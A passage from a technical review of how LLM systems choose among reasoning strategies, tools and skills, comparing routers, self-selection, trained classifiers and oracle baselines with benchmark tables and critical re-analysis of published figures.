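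*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) defends measuring label accuracy separately because final accuracy mixes selection with execution and outside noise, so a selector can get worse without any visible effect on tasks that tolerate errors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) objects that label accuracy can't show whether the choice improved the end result or saved money. That objection is decisive for anyone deciding whether to use a selector at all. Label accuracy is still useful for finding out why a selector fails, but for that purpose, accuracy on the discordant questions alone is much more informative than the overall figure.

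The mix of test questions also matters, because inputs can be worded to steer a selector. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a rule that read only surface flags chose correctly in all 16 cases where the flags matched the request and in none of the 10 where they didn't.

### Adding the cost of each choice

Under-escalation, here sending B a question that only A can solve, loses a correct answer but saves 3 units. Over-escalation, sending A a question that B could have solved or that neither can solve, wastes 3 units. It also loses a correct answer when only B could have solved the question.

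The general rule of score minus λ times cost turns this into a threshold. The questions that both strategies solve, or neither does, cancel out, so the selector should pay for A only when

P(only A solves x) − P(only B solves x) > λ × 3.

If the operator would spend one unit to raise the chance of a right answer by 5 points, λ is 0.05 and the difference has to exceed 15 points. The average difference over all 1,000 questions is only 15% − 10% = 5 points, so an operator without information about the individual question should always use B. A selector becomes worthwhile by finding the questions where the difference is much larger.

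The fair baseline also depends on cost. The selector above matched the 65% accuracy of always using A while spending 1.39 units per question instead of 4, which is a good result if the aim was to save money. To account for cost, *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) uses random routing at the same budget as a baseline. This baseline's accuracy is the average of the two options' accuracies, weighted by how often the selector uses each. The selector above sends 13% of the questions to A, so random routing at this rate would score 0.13 × 65% + 0.87 × 60%, or about 60.7%. The selector therefore scores 4.3 points higher at equal spending.

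Sending the hardest questions to the strongest option can waste the budget, because these are often questions that no option in the pool can solve. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) separates a weak model's expected loss into a part that a better predictor would remove and a part that comes from noise in the answers, and shows that using a better predictor doesn't help where the noise dominates. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found a similar pattern when it ranked questions by difficulty. Escalating those between the 60th and 80th percentiles gave significantly higher accuracy than escalating the top fifth on all but one dataset. In a pool of 20 models, routing by difficulty did worse than random routing at a budget of $2.50 per 1,000 questions. Many of the hardest questions also produced the longest outputs, which used up the budget.

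### Several choices in a row

An agent may have to choose a tool or procedure at every step of a task. If each of n choices is wrong with probability e, a share f of the errors is fatal, and the errors are independent, the probability that the agent makes no fatal error is (1 − e × f)ⁿ.

If every wrong choice is fatal to the final answer, a planner that makes ten independent choices, each right 95% of the time, has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance of avoiding a fatal error. If half of the errors are harmless, the chance is 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. To keep it at 90% when every error is fatal, each choice has to be right about 99% of the time. These figures cover selection only, so final accuracy is the figure multiplied by the probability that the chosen steps work.

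The 60% estimate depends on errors being independent, which is a strong assumption. The share of tasks with no errors would be 95% if the errors always fell on the same 5% of tasks, and only 50% if no two errors ever fell on the same task. Real errors probably cluster, because a confusing task is confusing at several steps, so 60% is somewhat pessimistic. Agents can also notice a wrong choice and undo it, which lowers f. How well a selector does on a long task therefore depends heavily on whether its mistakes are recoverable, whereas a selector that chooses once per question cannot correct a wrong choice unless the system checks the answer.

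### Replacing the selector with a perfect one

The most direct way to measure how much wrong choices lower accuracy is to replace the selector with a perfect one and keep everything else fixed. *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) did this early on for systems that can look up documents before answering. A classifier with 770 million parameters chose among three strategies: answering without documents, retrieving documents once, and alternating repeatedly between retrieval and reasoning. The test covered six question-answering datasets.

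| Model | Always the loop | Trained classifier | Perfect classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 43.7% | 42.1% | 49.9% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 45.2% | 43.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 49.0% | 58.6% |

Wrong choices lowered accuracy by 7.8 to 9.6 points compared with a perfect classifier. The trained classifier was slightly less accurate than always using the loop, but it took 41% to 53% as long per question. The perfect classifier was even faster. The real loss in accuracy is probably smaller, because the models are old and the perfect classifier's score includes some lucky runs.

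The classifier's label accuracy was 54.5%. It sent 34% of the questions that needed the loop to a simpler strategy, which usually leads to a wrong answer. It sent 69% of the questions that needed no documents to a more complex strategy, which mostly wastes time but can also cause a wrong answer. One test question was which famous company changed its logo to a flat sans serif font in its first major change since 1999. GPT-3.5 correctly answered Google without documents, but answered Microsoft when another system gave it retrieved text about Microsoft's redesign.

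Jeong and colleagues also trained a version of the classifier only on recorded outcomes, leaving out the labels they had guessed from the type of dataset. Its label accuracy was higher, at 60.3%, but the system's answers were worse. Questions that all three strategies failed have no label in the recorded outcomes, so the classifier learned little about questions like these.

In a newer comparison of six strategies by Zhou and colleagues, the best classifier averaged 53.1% on held-out questions across four models, against 50.3% for the best fixed strategy. The oracle scored 18.6 points above the best fixed strategy, so by the same generous measure, the classifier's wrong choices still lowered accuracy by about 16 points. A perfect selector can also save money without improving accuracy. *One Size Does Not Fit All!* (2026) gives each HotpotQA question the cheapest of 12 combinations of search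 effort and reasoning effort that answers it correctly, and finds that a substantial share needs only the low or medium settings.

Experiments with agents address the same question by removing the wrong options. In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks that they can rarely solve without a particular skill. A skill is a written procedure with instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent got either only the right skills or the right skills plus five distractors, three of which resembled the right skill but didn't apply. The selection score is 100 when the agent uses all the right skills and no others.

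| Model | Tasks solved, right skills only | Tasks solved, with distractors | Selection score, without and with distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 80% | 100, 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 76% | 100, 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 70% | 98, 78 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66% | 54% | 92, 86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32% | 26% | 88, 66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18% | 14% | 92, 44 |

Selection and final accuracy were only loosely connected. Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection score fell by 20 points and its share of tasks solved by 2, while Kimi K2.6's selection score fell by 6 points and its share of tasks solved by 12. All the results are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs per condition, so a 2-point difference may be a single run. Most of the weaker models' failures were unrelated to selection. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 68% of the tasks even when given only the right skills, and distractors raised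 that by 6 points.

Opus 4.7 also followed the steps of the right skills less faithfully when distractors were present (77.2% against 86.5% without them), so the extra material may have interfered with execution as well as selection. The gap between the two conditions therefore doesn't measure selection errors alone.

Distractor tools reduce accuracy least when a model can solve the problems without tools. In *ToolMATH* (2026), adding five distractors to the right tools left GPT-5's accuracy at 99.2%, because it called a tool on only about 4% to 5% of the problems. Claude 4.6 fell from 98.4% to 97.8%, and GPT-4o-mini, which used tools on 86% of the problems, fell from 57.9% to 55.3%.

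The loss is much larger when a task needs many tools and the menu is crowded. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) gave agents an average of 13 right tools per task, then added three "blocker" variants of each, for a menu of about 53. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy fell from 76% to 48%, while two other models that started at 100% fell only to 96% and 92%. If a task took ten tool choices, a fatal error rate of 4.5% per choice would explain GPT-6-Luna's drop. A system that tries uncertain tools in separate branches before committing to one raised the same model to 88% with the crowded menu. Accuracy with only the right tools, 76% here, is therefore not an upper limit for a system that can try several options and compare the results.

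## Asking the model to choose from a described list

In self-selection, the model that will answer a question first picks a strategy from a prompt that lists the options with a short description of each. The method needs no recorded results or trained classifier, and an operator can add an option by writing one more description. But the descriptions have to make clear which questions each option suits, and the model has to judge how well it would do with each one.

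### Rating seven methods before answering

An early version is Meta-Reasoning Prompting, which Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Meta Reasoning for Large Language Models*. The model chooses from seven prompting methods, none of which uses tools. Three of them are chain of thought, Self-Refine and a simplified Tree of Thoughts, in which the model writes several candidate answers and votes for the most promising. The other four change what the model writes before it answers. Analogical prompting has it recall and solve similar problems, and step-back prompting has it state the general principles involved. Solo performance prompting has it play several experts who discuss the problem, and SimToM has it work out what a character in a story knows.

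The model reads a description of each method, which Gao and colleagues took from the abstract of the paper that proposed it. The prompt asks for a rating of each method's suitability from 1 to 7, warns against underestimating the question's difficulty, and tells the model to choose the method with the highest rating. In symbols:

sᵢ = M(pᵢ ‖ p_MR ‖ x₀) for i = 1, …, n

k = arg maxᵢ sᵢ

y₀ = αₖ(x₀)

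Here x₀ is the question, pᵢ is the description of method i, p_MR is the set of instructions for choosing, and ‖ means joining texts. The model M gives each of the n methods a score sᵢ. The highest-scoring method is number k, written αₖ, and y₀ is the answer from running it on the question. As written, the first formula needs one call per method, but in the example that Gao and colleagues print, the model scores all seven methods in a single reply, so choosing adds only one call.

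The question in that example is a Game of 24 puzzle with the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 7. The model gives Tree of Thoughts a 6, because the puzzle requires trying different combinations and backing out of dead ends. Self-Refine gets a 4, chain of thought and analogical prompting a 3, step-back and solo performance prompting a 2, and SimToM a 1. The model therefore runs Tree of Thoughts. (One solution is 4 × (7 − 2 + 1).)

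Choosing Tree of Thoughts for the Game of 24 is easy, and the description may have revealed the answer, since the Tree of Thoughts paper used that game as a test. Abstracts are also a doubtful source of descriptions because they mostly report where a method succeeded, so a model that reads them learns little about when to avoid it.

The table compares self-selection with the best of the seven methods on each task, using GPT-4.

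| Task | Questions | Self-selection | Best single method | Rank of self-selection among the eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 92.1% | 94.2% (Tree of Thoughts) | 7th |
| Game of 24 | 100 | 31.0% | 41.0% (Tree of Thoughts) | 2nd |
| Trivia Creative Writing | 100 | 79.6% | 86.1% (solo performance) | 2nd |
| HotpotQA | 300 | 79.7% | 81.0% (step-back) | 3rd |
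| BigToM (social reasoning) | 100 | 57.0% | 59.0% (SimToM) | 2nd |
| Code Readability | 300 | 86.7% | 87.2% (Self-Refine) | 2nd |
| MMLU (school science) | 151 | 85.4% | 94.7% (analogical) | 5th |
| Mean of the seven | | 73.1% | 77.6% | |

Self-selection came second on four tasks and first on none, but it still has the highest mean because every fixed method does badly on at least one task. Gao and colleagues report means of 77.2% for self-selection and 72.5% for Tree of Thoughts, the best fixed method. However, the scores in those rows average 73.1% and 69.5%, so the lead is 3.6 points instead of 4.7. Using the best method for each task would give 77.6%, so self-selection closed a little under half of the gap between Tree of Thoughts and that score.

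Self-selection's lead also depends on giving the 100 Game of 24 puzzles the same weight as the 1,319 GSM8K questions. If every question counts equally, self-selection gets about 84.8% and the best fixed method, now Self-Refine, gets 83.4%. On the Game of 24, the six methods other than Tree of Thoughts solved between 4% and 17% of the puzzles. Self-selection's score of 31% would fit a model that picked Tree of Thoughts for roughly 70% of the puzzles.

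With GPT-3.5, self-selection averaged 49.2% over the seven tasks, behind solo performance prompting at 52.1% and two other fixed methods. (The printed means are all 5 to 13 points too low, but solo performance prompting leads in those too.) Gao and colleagues traced the failures to wrong ratings, mistaken facts and faulty reasoning, and concluded that a weaker model can't assess its own abilities well enough to choose. That explanation is plausible but untested, since they compared only two models.

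### Self-selection against a trained classifier

Zhou and colleagues tested self-selection and a trained classifier on the same questions. They split their 761 questions into 532 for training and 229 for testing, keeping each benchmark's share the same in both sets. As is usual, they labelled each training question with the strategy that solved it using the least compute. They dropped questions that no strategy solved from the training set but counted them as wrong answers in the test. This left 300 to 400 labelled examples for each of the four models, and they trained a separate classifier for each.

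The classifiers used three kinds of input: 22 hand-made features, the question's embedding, and the two combined. Ten of the hand-made features record which benchmark the question came from, and the rest cover properties such as its length and whether it contains code. The main type of classifier was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each strategy and picks the strategy with the highest total. For self-selection, each model read the question and named one of the same six strategies, without any examples.

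The table gives the percentage of the 229 test questions that each selector got right. The result for hand-made features comes from a small neural network, which did better on them than logistic regression.

| Selector | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-30B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always direct answering | 60.3 | 55.5 | 49.8 | 24.9 | 47.6 |
| Best fixed strategy | 62.4 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 32.8 | 50.3 |
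| Self-selection | 60.3 | 56.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 46.7 |
| Classifier, hand-made features | 62.4 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 37.1 | 52.1 |
| Classifier, embedding | 64.2 | 61.9 | 53.3 | 32.3 | 52.9 |
| Classifier, both | 64.2 | 61.0 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Oracle | 72.9 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 56.8 | 68.9 |

Zhou and colleagues use direct answering as the baseline, and by that measure the best classifier recovers (53.1 − 47.6) / (68.9 − 47.6), or 26%, of the possible gain. With the best fixed strategy as the baseline, it recovers (53.1 − 50.3) / (68.9 − 50.3), or 15%. The second figure is the relevant one, because an operator who has run all six strategies on 532 questions already knows which is best on average.

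The gain over the best fixed strategy, 2.8 points, is about six of the 229 test questions. It ranges from nothing for Qwen3-30B to about a dozen questions for Gemini-3-Flash. If the classifier and the best fixed strategy had different outcomes on 40 questions for a given model, chance would typically move the net difference by about six in either direction, and Zhou and colleagues tested only one split of the data. Much of the gain also doesn't require understanding the question. Hand-made features, which largely identify the benchmark, give 52.1%, but questions outside a test don't come labeled with a benchmark.

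The token savings are more convincing. GPT-5 used about 7,000 tokens per question with the classifier, compared with 3,500 when it always answered directly and 14,000 when it always used ReAct. Randomly sending a third of the questions to ReAct and answering the rest directly would use about as many tokens as the classifier and score about 61.0%. The classifier scored 64.2%, or about seven more correct answers.

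Self-selection averaged 46.7%, below even direct answering, based on the 60.3% that the results table gives for GPT-5. The paper's text instead gives 67.1% for GPT-5 and an average of 48.4%. The lower score is probably right, because Zhou and colleagues write that GPT-5's self-selection still trails the classifier, which would be false at 67.1%. GPT-5's other scores also match whole numbers of correct answers out of 229, but 67.1% doesn't, since 153 correct answers make 66.8% and 154 make 67.2%.

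If the 60.3% figure is right, the claim that self-selection works only for the strongest model no longer holds. GPT-5 gained nothing from self-selection, and only Gemini-3-Flash beat its best fixed strategy, by three questions.

### Which strategies the models over-chose

The share of test questions each selector sent to each strategy shows how the failures happened. The classifier here is the one that uses both kinds of input.

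| Model | Selector | Direct | Chain of thought | ReAct | Plan-then-execute | Code execution | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | classifier | 65.9% | 9.6% | 14.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | itself | 65.1% | 18.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | classifier | 73.4% | 13.5% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | itself | 72.1% | 10.9% | 16.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
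| Qwen3-Max | classifier | 58.9% | 19.7% | 2.6% | 7.0% | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | itself | 21.4% | 10.9% | 42.4% | 3.5% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | classifier | 47.2% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 3.1% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | itself | 16.6% | 29.3% | 48.0% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues write that GPT-5 over-selects direct answering, choosing it 65% of the time. But the classifier picked direct answering for GPT-5 slightly more often, so the two selectors differ mainly in which questions they assigned to it. According to one caption in the paper, GPT-5 chose direct answering every time. That contradicts the table above, though it would explain why GPT-5 scored exactly the same with self-selection as with direct answering. GPT-5 also chose plan-then-execute, its best strategy on recent events, for only one question.

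Zhou and colleagues blame the two Qwen models' low scores on their preference for ReAct, which doesn't quite work as an explanation because ReAct was the best fixed strategy for both models over all 761 questions. If the same is true of the test questions, always using ReAct would have beaten self-selection by 8.3 points for Qwen3-Max and 5.3 for Qwen3-30B. A selector can score lower than always using ReAct only because of the questions it sends to other strategies. Qwen3-Max, for instance, chose code execution, its weakest strategy on average, for 22% of the questions.

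### Favouring one approach without a list

A model can favour one approach to a problem even without a list to choose from. In *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 500 solutions to each of a sample of AIME problems. They used a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, to group the solutions by approach, such as algebra or geometry. The most common approach often had more than twice as many solutions as all the others combined. They call this strategy-selection bias, using "strategy" to mean an approach within a chain of thought, not a procedure wrapped around a model.

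The bias can help. Wu and colleagues rank the approaches by error rate and prove that moving probability towards the more reliable ones lowers the expected error. Suppose one approach succeeds 60% of the time and another 30%. A model that uses both equally often will be right 45% of the time. Using the better one for 70% of its attempts raises this to 51%, while using the worse one for 70% lowers it to 39%. They assume that approaches that need more steps fail more often, so a bias towards short solutions helps and a bias towards long ones hurts.

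The proposed remedy is to have the model list possible approaches and try each one equally often, instead of choosing one. The system then drops the approaches whose answers disagree most with each other and takes a majority vote over the rest. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 3.3% (one problem) with ordinary voting to 23.3% (seven problems). On AIME 2024, GPT-4.1-mini went from 60.0% (18 problems) to 73.3% (22 problems) with the best variant. Both samples are small. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, was also more biased, as its distribution over approaches was 53% further from uniform than GPT-4.1-mini's. The drawback is that the remedy needs 16 or more attempts per question, while self-selection needs one extra call.

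### When the right option is easy to recognise

Choosing is much easier when each kind of question has one correct tool and the question's wording shows which one. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses four programs for formal reasoning. Pyke applies if-then rules, Prover9 proves statements in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), MiniZinc searches for arrangements that satisfy a set of constraints, and Z3 checks whether a set of conditions can hold together. The model reads a problem, names its type and translates it into the matching solver's language. The solver then works out the answer.

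The next table gives the share of problems for which each model picked the right solver, its final accuracy, and its final accuracy when the solver was chosen at random. Xu and colleagues trained the three small models on about 5,000 of GPT-4o's translations before measuring their final accuracies.

| Model | Right solver | Final accuracy | Final accuracy, random solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
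| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 92.1% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99.3% | 73.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.7% | 50.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 92.9% | 59.6% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 41.0% | 26.0% |

Choosing the wrong solver usually leads to a wrong answer. A random selector picks the right solver a quarter of the time. At GPT-4o's usual accuracy, those problems account for 23 of the random selector's 29 points, so a wrong solver got only about 8% of its problems right. But wrong choices are rare, and translation is the main limit on accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose slightly better than GPT-4o but scored 19 points lower. Qwen-2.5-7B chose the right solver 97.7% of the time but solved only 12.6% of the problems before the extra training, mostly because it wrote code that the solvers couldn't read.

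The test also makes choosing easier than it would be in practice. The problems come from five datasets, each with its own style and matched to one solver, so the model only has to recognise the dataset to name the solver. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are controlled. They also found that GPT-4o misidentified the problem type more often in puzzles about ordering three objects than in puzzles about ordering seven, because shorter texts have fewer clues.

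Choosing gets harder when several options fit and one is just more specific. In *Mechanism-level routing failure in LLMs over Lean-verified algebraic structures*, Cázares, Zhang and Ma (2026) asked two models which of 13 proof mechanisms lay behind each of 22 short algebraic statements, all with computer-checked proofs. Without hints, gpt-oss-120b was right 80.3% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 68.2%.

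The most common mistake involved the Chinese remainder theorem, which can split arithmetic modulo 21 into arithmetic modulo 3 and modulo 7. In seven of its 12 answers about statements proved this way, gpt-oss-120b chose "ring equivalence", the general term for two number systems with the same structure. That label is true but too broad. When Cázares and colleagues added a hint from the formal proof, the mistake disappeared, and overall accuracy rose to 90.9% and 81.8%. But the hint often names the mechanism, so this mostly shows that the models can use a clear clue. The 10.6-point gain for gpt-oss-120b also comes from only two or three of the 22 statements, because the three runs of each statement were nearly identical.

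When a model picks a reasoning strategy from a list, direct answering, chain of thought and ReAct can all plausibly suit the same factual question, and the question's wording doesn't show whether the model knows the answer.

### Choosing from a growing list of skills

Agents face the same kind of choice with skills, and their lists can be far longer than six or seven entries. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on synthetic lists of 5 to 200 skills, with each request written to match exactly one. Both models were right more than 90% of the time with up to about 20 skills, and about 20% of the time with 200. The paper likens this to a phase transition, a sudden collapse beyond a critical size. The curve it fits is smoother than that:

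accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a short list, κ is the list length at which accuracy has halved (92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o), and γ sets how steeply accuracy declines. The fitted values imply an accuracy of roughly 70% with 50 skills and a little over 40% with 100.

Similar descriptions lowered accuracy more than the length of the list did. With 20 clearly different skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both chose correctly every time. Adding one look-alike for each skill, such as "compute average" next to "calculate sum", lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 points, and adding two lowered it by 17 to 63. With ten skills and two look-alikes each, the stronger model, GPT-4o, was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Including each skill's full instructions, from about 30 to 300 tokens, made no clear difference. This suggests that descriptions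 in a pool of strategies should state how each option differs from the one most like it.

These experiments only asked the model to name a skill. In practice, agents usually see only skill names and short descriptions, and must decide for themselves whether to open a skill's full instructions. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 177 tasks and eight models in two harnesses (the programs that run a model as an agent). In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the relevant skill in 97% of runs, while GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 32%. In Codex, the same two models reached 71% and 65%, so the result depends heavily on the harness as well as the model. Once GLM-5.1 had opened a skill in Claude Code, it followed the procedure as faithfully as Claude Opus 4.8 did.

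When Han and colleagues lengthened the list from one skill to ten, the models opened the right skill less often, but going from 10 to 30 changed little further. In most failures the model chose no skill at all, and models rarely opened a wrong one. Putting the skill's full text in the prompt from the start mainly helped the models that seldom opened it, and made little difference to how well they followed it.

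Models also use skills they don't need. On 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but didn't require the skill, the models that were best at using skills tended to make this mistake most, although the comparison covers only six models. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs that opened the right skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. The skill helped only when the model followed it reasonably closely, and runs that followed it poorly did worse than runs without it.

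Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested a much longer list by adding up to 10,000 irrelevant skills to the relevant ones that come with 82 tasks. The table averages results over three models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. It compares agents that choose skills while working on the task with the same models making a separate call only to choose skills.

| Irrelevant skills | Relevant skills opened while working | Tasks solved | Relevant skills picked in a separate call |
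| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.6% | 51.6% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 49.4% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 38.6% | 73.9% |

With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the agents opened no skill in 51.6% of runs, up from 9.3%. They loaded wrong skills too rarely to explain the decline in relevant skills opened. The share of tasks solved fell less than the share of skills opened, because the agents often solved tasks without them. Without any skills, they solved about 29% of tasks. Liu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the tasks. The share of relevant skills it opened fell from 81% to 31%, but the share of tasks it solved fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

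The content of the irrelevant skills causes more of the problem than the length they add to the prompt. On a subset of ten tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the text of every irrelevant skill with placeholders of about the same length. The agents then opened 63.9% of the relevant skills, compared with 18.6% with the original text. Replacing only the descriptions raised the rate almost as much, to 63.3%, though with fewer runs.

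Telling the agent to think about skills first helped less, raising the share to 44.6%. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control task, opened only the first, and failed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the descriptions act as many small instructions that compete with the task, which would explain why a call that only chooses is more reliable. This is their interpretation of the agents' behaviour, as they didn't examine the models' internal processing.

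A practical remedy is to choose the skills first and show the agent only those, at most five in this experiment. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, this raised the share of tasks solved from 38.6% to 51.6%, the same as with no irrelevant skills, and cut the tokens per run from 1.97 million to 0.55 million. Choosing took a median of 19 seconds.

With 10,000 irrelevant skills, the list is too long for one prompt, so Liu and colleagues had a model write several search queries, retrieve candidates by embedding similarity, and choose five of them. Agents with this shortlist solved 50.4% of the tasks, compared with 41.5% when similarity alone picked the five skills. Any fixed shortlist can leave out something the agent needs later. The tasks have 2.5 relevant skills on average, and the model's shortlist contained 1.8 of these when the list also included 1,000 irrelevant skills.

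## Training a selector on recorded outcomes

A written description can't show how often a strategy works for a particular model on a particular kind of question. Running the strategy can. Trained selectors therefore start from a record of past runs, and most follow the same recipe:

1. Run every strategy in the pool on training questions with known answers, several times each if the output is partly random.
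2. Record whether each answer was right and how many tokens it took.
3. Turn the record into targets, meaning the outputs that the selector should produce for each training question.
4. Fit a predictor that maps the text of a question to its targets.
5. For a new question, choose the strategy with the highest predicted success minus λ times its predicted cost.

*Route to Reason* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows these steps closely. It pairs six open models with four strategies: the bare question, chain of thought, code execution, and Chain-of-Draft, which asks for short notes instead of full reasoning steps. Answering its 2,100 questions once with each of the 24 pairs takes about 50,000 runs. Two small neural networks then estimate each pair's chance of success and the length of its answer.

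For a school word problem about two cousins, the networks predicted that Qwen2.5-14B with chain of thought would have a 98.2% chance of success and use 276 tokens. For the larger QwQ-32B with the same strategy, they predicted 99.1% and 1,132 tokens. The selector ranked the smaller model higher because, at the chosen λ, the extra 0.9 points didn't outweigh the 856 additional tokens. Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly in 170 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B with chain of thought answered the same problem wrongly, despite an estimated 94.8% chance of success.

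Recording outcomes takes the most compute, but a small record may be enough. The success predictions improved little beyond about 5,000 training samples. The training set had only about 1,470 questions, so a sample must be a single recorded run, and 5,000 runs cover about 210 questions with all 24 options.

### What the targets should be

Suppose a developer runs three strategies five times on each of four questions. Direct answering costs 1 unit, code execution 3 and ReAct 4. The last three columns show the best strategy according to each kind of target.

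| Question | Direct | Code | ReAct | Highest success rate | Cheapest with any success | Success rate − 0.05 × cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | three-way tie | direct | direct (0.95) |
| B | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | code | direct | code (0.85) |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | ReAct | direct | ReAct (0.60) |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | none | none | direct (−0.05) |

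A single "best strategy" label is arbitrary for question A because several strategies tie, and training on it penalises the selector for choosing code or ReAct, although both would have answered correctly. Labelling each question with the cheapest strategy that solved it breaks the tie, but it labels question C "direct" because of one lucky run. If the developer had run each strategy only once, C would be labelled "direct" 20% of the time and "ReAct" 64% of the time, and would get no label the other 16%.

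Question D has no best strategy. Many developers drop such questions, so the selector never trains on the hardest ones. Others give them a default label, and the selector learns to choose the default whenever a question looks unsolvable.

Estimating a separate success probability for each strategy avoids the ties. For question A, all three predictions are near 1. Question D can stay in the training set with all three predictions near 0, and the cost term then selects the cheapest strategy for it. The drawback is that much of the predictor's training goes into estimating how hard a question is, while the choice depends only on the differences between strategies.

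### One label per question

In *Learning to Reason Dynamically in LLMs via Optimal Reasoning Trajectories Search*, Yue, Yao and colleagues (2024) label each question with a sequence of actions. In their system, DOTS, the model can first rewrite the question or split it into parts. It then solves the question in prose or with a program, and can finally check its answer and try again if the check fails. The first and last stages are optional, so there are 12 possible sequences.

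To label a training question, a search runs all the sequences a few times, keeps the ones with the highest success rates, and runs those again. If sequences tie, it chooses the shorter one. GPT-4o then writes an explanation of why the chosen sequence suits the question. The planner, a fine-tuned version of the small model Llama-3-8B, learns to produce both the explanation and the sequence for a larger model to follow. Yue and colleagues train only on discordant questions.

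With GPT-4o-mini as the solver, DOTS averaged 66.5% over four tasks, against 63.0% for the best fixed method, Self-Refine. With Llama-3-70B the averages were 58.5% and 56.6%. Using the best fixed method for each task would have given GPT-4o-mini 65.6%, so most of the 3.5-point gain could come from matching methods to tasks. The comparison also covered only five published prompting methods and left out the 12 sequences in the pool, one of which might do better than Self-Refine if used for every question. A planner that learned only the sequences, without the explanations, scored 60.8%, below Self-Refine.

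Parekh, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Strategy Planning for Efficient Question Answering with Large Language Models*, use a fixed order of preference to pick the training label when several strategies answer a question correctly. Their system, DyPlan, answers questions that require combining several facts. Its options, in order, are direct answering, splitting the question into sub-questions, chain of thought, and retrieval, which adds three Wikipedia passages to the prompt. The label for each question is the first option that gives the right answer, or retrieval if none does. The same model, Llama-3-8B, learns both to choose an option and to carry it out. A second version, DyPlan-verify, also learns to check its answer and choose again if the check fails.

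The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. The last column combines a perfect choice of strategy with answers from the model before the extra training.

| Dataset | Always retrieval | DyPlan | DyPlan-verify | Perfect choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 36.8 | 36.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.8 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 51.3 |
| MuSiQue | 9.3 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 14.2 |
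| Mean | 26.3 | 28.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |

Parekh and colleagues report average relative gains across the datasets of 7% for DyPlan and 13% for DyPlan-verify, or 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. On HotpotQA, always using retrieval was still slightly better. DyPlan recovers about 15% of the gap between always using retrieval and a perfect choice of strategy, the same share as the embedding classifier of Zhou and colleagues. DyPlan-verify recovers 27%, but it can try more than one strategy. The savings are clearer, with DyPlan using 32% fewer tokens and 26% fewer retrievals than always retrieving, and DyPlan-verify using 11% and 19% fewer.

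Labeling questions that every strategy fails as "retrieval" has a large effect on MuSiQue, where even a perfect choice of strategy solves only 14.2% of questions. If the training questions are similar, about 86% of them get that label because every strategy failed. DyPlan used retrieval for 98% of the MuSiQue test questions. The order of preference has a smaller effect. Putting chain of thought ahead of sub-questions lowered DyPlan's HotpotQA score from 36.1% to 35.4% and its use of retrieval from 76% to 69% of questions.

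DyPlan also allows a direct comparison with self-selection. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the same model without the extra training chose retrieval for 97% of questions and scored 32.1%, and adding a few examples to the prompt lowered its score to 28.7%. With the extra training, the model scored 37.8%.

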